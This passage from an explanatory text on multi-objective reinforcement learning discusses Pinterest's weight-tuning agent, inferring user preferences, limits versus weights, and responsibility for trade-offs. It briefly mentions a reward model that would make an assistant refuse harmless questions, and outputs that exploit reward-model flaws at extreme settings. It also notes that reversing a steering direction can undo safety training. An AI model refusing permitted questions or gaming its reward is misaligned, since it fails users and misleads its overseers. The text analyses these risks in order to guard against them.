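If the Pareto front changes after testing, a setting that tested well can select the wrong policy. In the robot example from the first section, a weight of 0.8 on speed selects running, which returns (10, 2), over walking, which returns (6, 8). Suppose that on ice, running returns only (4, 1) because the robot keeps falling, while walking returns (5, 7). Walking is now better on both objectives, but an agent that has learned to run at 0.8 will keep running unless it can detect the ice and has trained on it.

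## Choosing the setting in a deployed system

A live service keeps changing, so its operator may have to choose a setting many times. Pinterest, where people save images called Pins, ranks about 2,000 candidate Pins for each user's home feed. A model predicts several outcomes for each Pin, and a weighted sum of the predictions decides the order. The company used to apply one set of weights to everyone, and changing them often took weeks or months of experiments. *A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that picks the weights for each request instead.

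The agent controls two weights that together account for almost 90 per cent of a Pin's score. One rewards saves, and the other rewards related-Pin impressions, which count how often a user sees a Pin shown in connection with another. Each weight has seven allowed values, so the agent chooses among 49 pairs. To collect training data, the system picks a pair at random for 1.25 per cent of requests and records what the user does. A network learns two value functions, $Q_{\text{save}}$ and $Q_{\text{rel}}$, from 14 days of these records. $Q_{\text{save}}$ estimates the probability that a request leads to at least one save, and $Q_{\text{rel}}$ estimates the probability that it leads to at least one related-Pin impression.

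A single coefficient $\alpha$ then selects the policy:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a\ \bigl(\alpha\,Q_{\text{rel}}(s,a) + (1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{save}}(s,a)\bigr)$$

This is the method of combining value estimates at decision time, applied to a one-step task. Suppose one pair of ranking weights gives a request a 10 per cent chance of a save and a 30 per cent chance of a related-Pin impression, and another pair gives 8 and 42 per cent. The agent picks the first pair when $\alpha$ is below 0.143 and the second when it is above. The threshold is this low because the gap between the pairs is six times as large for impressions as for saves. As with the sensor's weights, $\alpha$ alone is therefore a poor guide to how much Pinterest values saves.

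### What the logs predicted and what users did

Before trying a setting on users, Zhou and colleagues estimated its effect from seven further days of random choices. They kept the requests where the random pair matched the pair the setting would have chosen, about one in 49, and averaged the outcomes. They did this for 25 values of $\alpha$, discarded the dominated ones and plotted the rest for managers to choose from. Switching between these settings requires only a configuration change. The agent runs alongside the ranking model, so it adds no measurable delay, and the system returns to the old fixed weights if the agent fails or takes too long.

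Three settings ran live for two weeks, each on 1 per cent of home-feed traffic. The table gives percentage changes relative to the fixed weights. A session counts as successful if it includes at least one key positive action.

| $\alpha$ | Saves, predicted | Saves, live | Related-Pin impressions, predicted | Related-Pin impressions, live | Successful sessions, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | +2.77 | +2.26 | −0.30 | −0.21 | −0.09 |
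| 0.21 | +1.46 | +1.35 | +0.41 | −0.04 | −0.02 |
| 0.24 | +0.31 | +0.66 | +1.18 | +0.30 | +0.13 |

The setting works in the intended direction. Zhou and colleagues report correlations of 0.999 and 0.986 between predicted and live changes, but these are based on only three settings. Any coefficient that steadily trades one outcome for the other will produce a high correlation, even if the predictions are far too optimistic. At 0.24, the predicted gain in related-Pin impressions was four times the actual gain. Testing 0.17 also broke the team's rule of live-testing only settings predicted not to reduce either outcome.

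A second test let $\alpha$ differ between three groups of users. Regular savers had saved something on at least 4 of the past 28 days, casual users had been active on at least 4 of those days, and everyone else was in the third group.

| Group | $\alpha$ | Saves, predicted | Saves, live | Related-Pin impressions, predicted | Related-Pin impressions, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular savers | 0.28 | +0.02 | −0.09, +0.36, −0.11 | +0.75 | −0.30, −0.20, −0.33 |
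| Casual users | 0.07 | +10.34 | +7.62 | +0.49 | +0.10 |
| Casual users | 0.14 | +5.04 | +3.36 | +2.53 | +0.58 |
| Casual users | 0.18 | +2.36 | +1.90 | +3.26 | +1.02 |
| Everyone else | 0.17 | +4.87 | +1.70 | +0.50 | +0.13 |
| Everyone else | 0.31 | +3.12 | −1.42 | +2.23 | +0.55 |
| Everyone else | 0.35 | +0.70 | −2.44 | +3.23 | +0.73 |

For everyone else, predictions from the logs had saves rising at all three settings, but saves fell at two of them. The correlation between predicted and actual results was still 0.929. An operator could trust these predictions to rank the settings, but not to rule out a loss, which the team's rule required.

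Regular savers had the same $\alpha$ in all three versions of the test, so the differences between their three results show how much chance matters. Their saves varied by 0.47 percentage points under one policy. (One reported total must also be wrong or measured differently. It puts overall saves at −2.19 per cent for the version with the highest settings, which no plausible mix of the three groups could produce.)

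Some of the error may come from the baseline. The published range for the save weight is 10 to 200, and seven evenly spaced values across that range don't include the old fixed weight of 91.6. The random logs may therefore contain no exact match for the policy that every prediction uses as its reference, and Zhou and colleagues don't explain how they scored that policy.

They also tested whether choosing weights for each request matters, or whether the old weights were wrong. They gave everyone fixed weights equal to the agent's averages, which raised the impression weight from 9.1 to 11.83. Saves fell by 0.24 per cent with the fixed weights but rose by 0.12 per cent with the agent. Successful sessions rose by 0.02 per cent with the fixed weights and 0.11 per cent with the agent. These results favour the agent, although the difference in saves is smaller than the variation among regular savers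 under one policy.

### Inferring weights from choices

Pinterest's managers can compare measured outcomes, but someone with a new household robot has no such measurements and may not know what a weight of 0.3 on safety would do. In a doctoral thesis on energy management and similar applications, Lu (2025) lists unknown or hard-to-elicit preferences among the main obstacles to using multi-objective agents.

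In *Promptable Behaviors*, Hwang, Weihs and colleagues inferred the weights from things people find easier to provide than the weights themselves. They trained one policy to search simulated houses for objects, with weights on time, path length, exploring the house, seeing many objects and safety. They then froze the policy and tried three ways of finding a user's weights.

In the first, the user steers the robot through one search. The program looks for the weights under which the policy would most probably have taken the same actions:

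$$\min_{\mathbf{w}}\ -\sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t, \mathbf{w})$$

Only five numbers can change, so one demonstration is enough to produce an estimate. The estimate may be imprecise, because many weightings can lead to the same route.

The user can also compare routes. The program assumes that a user with weights $\mathbf{w}$ prefers route 1 to route 2 with probability

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\bigl(-\mathbf{w}\cdot(\mathbf{r}_1-\mathbf{r}_2)\bigr)}$$

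where $\mathbf{r}_1$ and $\mathbf{r}_2$ are the routes' total rewards, and finds the weights that best explain the answers. In a variant, the user compares two groups of routes, each produced under one weighting, which makes the difference easier to see. Finally, the user can describe the situation in words, such as a child sleeping nearby, and ChatGPT turns the description into weights.

Hwang and colleagues collected demonstrations and feedback for five scenarios. They compared the inferred weights with weights set by experts, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. Five people then saw a scenario and two routes, one made for that scenario and one for another. They picked the route that fit the scenario better, a choice that random guessing would get right half the time.

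| Input | Amount | Similarity to expert weights | Judges picked the intended route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 1 | 0.707 | 55.6% |
| Pairs of routes | 50 | 0.358 | 55.2% |
| Pairs of routes | 500 | 0.897 | not tested |
| Groups of two routes | 25 | 0.935 | 65.0% |
| Groups of five routes | 10 | 0.862 | 58.8% |
| Written instruction, with step-by-step reasoning | 1 | 0.614 | 60.0% |

The similarity scores are less impressive than they look, because five equal weights, which need no input from anyone, already score 0.45 against a preference for one objective alone and 0.63 against an equal preference for two. They score higher still if the expert left some weight on the other objectives. The written instruction did no better than equal weights on similarity but came second with the judges, so matching an expert's weights may be a poor guide to satisfying people.

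Group comparisons did best. The test was fairer to the alternatives than the number of answers suggests, because 50 pairs, 25 comparisons between groups of two and ten between groups of five all require watching 100 routes. But judges rated even the best method's route as the less suitable one about a third of the time, and there were only five judges.

The fit with 50 pairs may have failed because the logarithm of $P$ is nearly linear in $\mathbf{w}$ when the reward differences are small. A linear function of weights that sum to one is highest at a corner, where one objective has all the weight. Consistent with this, the pairwise estimates were the most concentrated. Multiplying $\mathbf{w}$ by a free scale factor would let the fit give weight to more than one objective.

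An operator can often choose a policy without knowing the user's precise weights. In the four-policy example, a user who prefers B to A must give the first objective a weight below 0.667, and one who also prefers B to C must give it a weight above 0.364. B is the best policy for every weight in between, so these two comparisons are enough to choose it. *Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Comparative Feedback* (Shao, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) likewise learns an unknown preference vector by asking users to compare policies.

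An agent's behaviour can disappoint the user even when the inferred weights are right. When Hwang and colleagues weighted safety four times as heavily as each other objective, the robot found its object in 50 per cent of searches, compared with 60 per cent at equal weights, and its average search lasted 52 steps instead of 86. Some of the extra safety probably comes from giving up sooner, but a parent who asks for quiet presumably still wants the robot to find the object.

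### Rankings, dilemmas and adjustable scales

A user who can't state weights may still know which objective comes first. In *Conciliator Steering*, Pyykölä, Bochenina and Ruotsalainen (2024) combine such a priority order with what they call reward transfer to look for the policy a user prefers. Their algorithm scores each run before averaging. They report that in Deep Sea Treasure it found user-preferred policies with simple interaction and negligible bias. With two objectives there are only two strict orders, and "treasure before time" fits every treasure weight above 0.5. The test therefore provides little evidence about how well an order would work with five objectives, or how the algorithm should decide how much time a larger treasure is worth. They also report that, on a laptop, the method used a fraction of the energy needed to train a small digit classifier, which is reassuring for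 frequent updates but isn't a comparison with other ways of learning preferences.

Other systems use concrete cases instead of numerical weights. *Learning to identify and settle dilemmas through contextual user preferences* argues that weighted preferences are often unintelligible. Its system detects situations where the objectives conflict, shows them to the user and learns from the action the user prefers in each one. The user can then favour comfort in one situation and low cost in another without finding a single weighting that suits both situations.

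Bo, Xu and colleagues (2025) designed three interfaces, called "select", "calibrate" and "learn", for activation steering in chatbots. In their example, a scale from −100 to 100 per cent moves restaurant advice from budget to luxury. Users can react to the advice at once, so a scale whose ends are easy to understand may be enough when the stakes are this low.

### Showing what a trade-off consists of

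A return vector tells a user how fast a robot goes and how much energy it saves, but not what it does. Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *TREX*, try to connect the two. For each of three preference settings, they

1. run a trained preference-conditioned agent for 25 episodes of up to 500 steps;
2. cut the recordings into overlapping pieces of 20 steps and group similar pieces into clusters;
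3. train one new policy on all the recordings, and another for each cluster with that cluster left out;
4. compare the returns of these policies and watch the clips nearest each cluster's centre.

If leaving out a cluster raises one return and lowers the other, the behaviour in that cluster probably helps set the trade-off. This was clearest in the simulated HalfCheetah at equal weights.

| Training recordings | Speed return | Energy return |
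|---|---|---|
| All | 1,781 | 2,129 |
| Without cluster 0 (small, slow hops) | 2,387 | 1,813 |
| Without cluster 1 | 2,206 | 2,004 |
| Without cluster 2 (long strides) | 1,273 | 2,360 |

Without the hops, the robot was 34 per cent faster and saved 15 per cent less energy. Without the long strides, the effect reversed. A user who saw both clips would have a better idea of what a change in weight might do. (The discussion in *TREX* states the effect of cluster 0 the wrong way round, but the clips agree with the table.)

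The explanations are less reliable in other cases. With a weight of 0.75 on speed, removing any of the six HalfCheetah clusters changed neither return by more than 5 per cent. On the Swimmer, with a weight of 0.25 on the first objective, the policy trained on all the recordings had a first-objective return 36 per cent above that of the agent it was meant to imitate. Removing clusters changed that return by at most 28 per cent, which is less than the imitation error. Rajapakse and colleagues acknowledge that such mismatches may distort the explanations. They report no repeated training runs, which would show how much returns vary by chance. They also report no tests with people, so it is unknown whether the clips help anyone choose a setting. Each cluster requires another training run, but only once per agent.

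### When a limit suits better than a weight

Many people who can't assign a weight to an objective can still set a limit on it. A warehouse manager may know that robots must stay at least a metre from staff without knowing how many parcels an hour to give up for each extra centimetre of distance.

Suppose policy A has returns of (10, 0) and policy B has returns of (7, 6). A user wants as much as possible of the first objective but requires an average of at least 3 on the second. If the agent uses A with probability $p$ and B otherwise, its average return on the second objective is $6(1-p)$. The largest $p$ that meets the requirement is 0.5, which gives average returns of (8.5, 3).

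The standard way to solve such a problem puts a price $\lambda$, called a multiplier, on the limited objective:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{\lambda \geq 0}\ J_1(\pi) + \lambda\,\bigl(J_2(\pi) - 3\bigr)$$

A is worth $10 - 3\lambda$ and B is worth $7 + 3\lambda$. These are equal at $\lambda = 0.5$, so one unit of the second objective is worth half a unit of the first. The weights 1 and 0.5 become (2/3, 1/3) when scaled to sum to one.

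The limit gives more information than those weights, under which A, B and every mixture of them score the same. Every limit between 0 and 6 corresponds to the same weights but gives a different result. For example, a limit of 2 gives (9, 2) and a limit of 4 gives (8, 4), both with a multiplier of 0.5.

The tie also complicates training. Suppose the developer starts with $\lambda = 0.4$ and, after each round, adds 0.1 times the shortfall on the second objective. The agent picks A, falls 3 short of the minimum, and $\lambda$ rises to 0.7. It then picks B, exceeds the minimum by 3, and $\lambda$ returns to 0.4. The rounds average (8.5, 3), but a developer who deploys only the latest policy gets either A, which falls below the minimum, or B, which scores 1.5 lower than that average on the first objective. To get the mixture, the developer has to keep both policies or train one that randomises.

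Limits are most useful when conditions change and the required level matters in itself. A city with a legal cap on pollution, for example, needs a limit, which fixes the outcome and lets the rate of exchange between objectives vary. A weight keeps that rate fixed, so the outcome changes with conditions. It is the better choice for the public transport operator who buys pollution credits, because the market supplies a real exchange rate.

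A limit also has drawbacks. It may be impossible to meet, it rules out 2.99 but allows 3.01, and it doesn't show how much of the first objective is lost to gain the last unit of the second. Moving from B to C, which has returns of (0, 10), lowers the first objective by 1.75 for each unit gained in the second, 3.5 times the rate between A and B. Someone who raises a limit from 5 to 7 may not notice this steeper trade-off, but displaying the multiplier beside the limit would make it visible.

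The even mixture meets the limit only on average, because half of all runs earn nothing on the second objective. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a different rule, in which the user ranks the objectives and sets a threshold for each except the last. Returns above a threshold count as equal to it, and a lower-ranked objective matters only when the higher ones tie. If the user ranks the second objective first, with a threshold of 3, policies B, C and D all count as 3 on it, and the rule selects D for its return of 8.2 on the first objective. D earns 0.3 less on that objective than the mixture does on average, but it meets the limit on every run.

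### Harms that no setting should trade away

With a weighted sum, enough profit can outweigh any harm. If safety has a weight of 0.9 and profit 0.1, more than 9 units of profit outweigh one unit of harm. At a safety weight of 0.99, it takes more than 99 units. Only a safety weight of 1 prevents this trade-off, and then the agent ignores profit altogether.

That may be acceptable when the harm is small, reversible and falls on the person who chose the weight. A rider who accepts a bumpier journey to arrive sooner gives up her own comfort. It is much harder to accept when the harm is a death, or when it falls on a pedestrian who never saw the setting. In *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert discuss low-impact reinforcement learning, where one objective is to finish a task and the other is to disturb as little else as possible. They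 note that safety usually has the higher priority there, even though it is not the "primary" objective. They contrast trading alignment against performance with first reaching a required level of alignment and then maximising performance.

Restricting the range of the weight is a simple way to impose such a level. In the example, capping the first objective's weight at 0.66 rules out A. But this works only while the returns stay the same. If B's return on the second objective fell from 6 to 2, the agent might still choose B at a permitted weight and fall below a minimum of 3. The operator must therefore check outcomes as well as settings. For severe harms, the operator also needs something that blocks the action itself, because training can only make a forbidden action unlikely, as with *ProSocialAlign*'s correction to its base model.

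Unlike an adjustable setting, a fixed limit also can't be turned down if the measure behind it is faulty. The reward model that scored refusals highly even for a question about yogurt would have produced an assistant that refused harmless questions for everyone if it had been used as a fixed limit. This risk is a reason to keep fixed limits few and specific, and to give someone the authority to revise them.

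### The case for choosing after training

Steering after training let Pinterest's managers see a range of measured outcomes before picking one, instead of comparing whatever experiments someone had happened to run. They could also reverse a bad choice without retraining. Adjusting the setting quickly matters for individuals too, since *Learning Adaptive Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (2024) points out that people's preferences about how a robot should move near them change over time and with context.

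*Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) presents these methods as a tool for pluralistic alignment, the attempt to build AI systems that can serve people with different values. Developers who use a single reward have to settle disagreements before training, usually in favour of the majority or themselves. With a steerable agent, two people can get different trade-offs from the same system. *Adaptive Alignment* (Harland, Dazeley and colleagues, 2024) also favours selecting a policy after learning, but treats the selection as an open problem when preferences are unknown or shifting. The problem remains open, given how often Hwang's judges preferred the wrong route.

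A setting can trade off only the objectives someone thought to include. At Pinterest, the $\alpha$ with the largest rise in saves also had the worst result for successful sessions, a metric the agent doesn't predict. Its value functions ignore anything beyond the current request, so they can't account for a user who saves more today and leaves next month. They also count 200 saves the same as one. A plotted curve can make these omissions easier to overlook, because people may assume it shows everything at stake.

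The reply is that a single reward omits the same things and doesn't show how it traded one objective against another. This is true, but it is a better reason to keep objectives separate than to use the dial. Pinterest uses a better protection. It tracks measures outside the trade-off, such as complaints and successful sessions, and reverses the change if they worsen, though a two-week test will still miss harms that develop slowly.

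Extreme settings raise a related problem with reward models. Suppose an answer gains 4 points by exploiting a flaw in one reward model. At equal weights the gain is worth 2, and a loss of 4 points on the other objective cancels it. If the first objective has all the weight, no loss on the other can cancel the gain. Developers should therefore trust reward models least at the ends of the dial, where they matter most. They can rescore the ends with reward models that training didn't use, ask people to judge the outputs, and offer only the part of the range that passes. Users who wanted an extreme setting lose something, but probably less than the dial's label suggests, because some of the gain there may come from exploiting flaws in the reward model.

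The worry about who holds the control is harder to answer. A setting that makes a model more careful can usually make it less careful, and reversing the sign of a classifier's scores can undo earlier safety training. Anyone with a model's parameters could fine-tune it to the same end, but that takes data, computing time and some skill, none of which is needed to change a coefficient. A developer who runs the model on its own servers can keep the coefficient there and accept only values within a checked range from users. Once the parameters are public, the developer can't enforce any range. A developer who plans to publish a model should therefore consider whether to publish its harmlessness adapter or steering direction as a separate, removable part.

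If a chatbot's menu offers a warmer or more concise style, the product might apply it by adding an instruction to the prompt, switching to another model or changing activations. Only the developer's documentation or a test can show which method it uses and whether the option can weaken a safety limit.

### Who answers for the result

Heiskanen's (2024) lecture slides, *Introduction to multi-objective reinforcement learning*, list moving responsibility for the trade-off from the engineer to the end user as a benefit. This has some merit, since the engineer was only guessing at the right trade-off. But a company could also use it as an excuse, letting customers choose the setting and blaming them when they choose badly.

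The customer chose very little, however. The developer picked the objectives, the reward models, the units, the range and the default, and a user who never opens the menu gets the default. At Pinterest, managers rather than users set $\alpha$, engineers fixed the 49 permitted pairs, and the agent picks one pair for each request. Except for what users reveal through their clicks, "user preference" in that system means what the company prefers for them.

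Responsibility can be assigned according to who makes these choices. A developer who sets the range should answer for the worst outcome within it, since a user can reach that outcome without breaking any rule. Operators who pick a point for other people should be able to show the measured alternatives and explain why they chose that point. Users can reasonably answer for their own choice if they saw what each option does and the consequences fall mainly on them. This can apply to a patient choosing between a stronger painkiller and a clearer head, but not to a driver choosing how closely her car passes cyclists, because the cyclists bear most of the risk.
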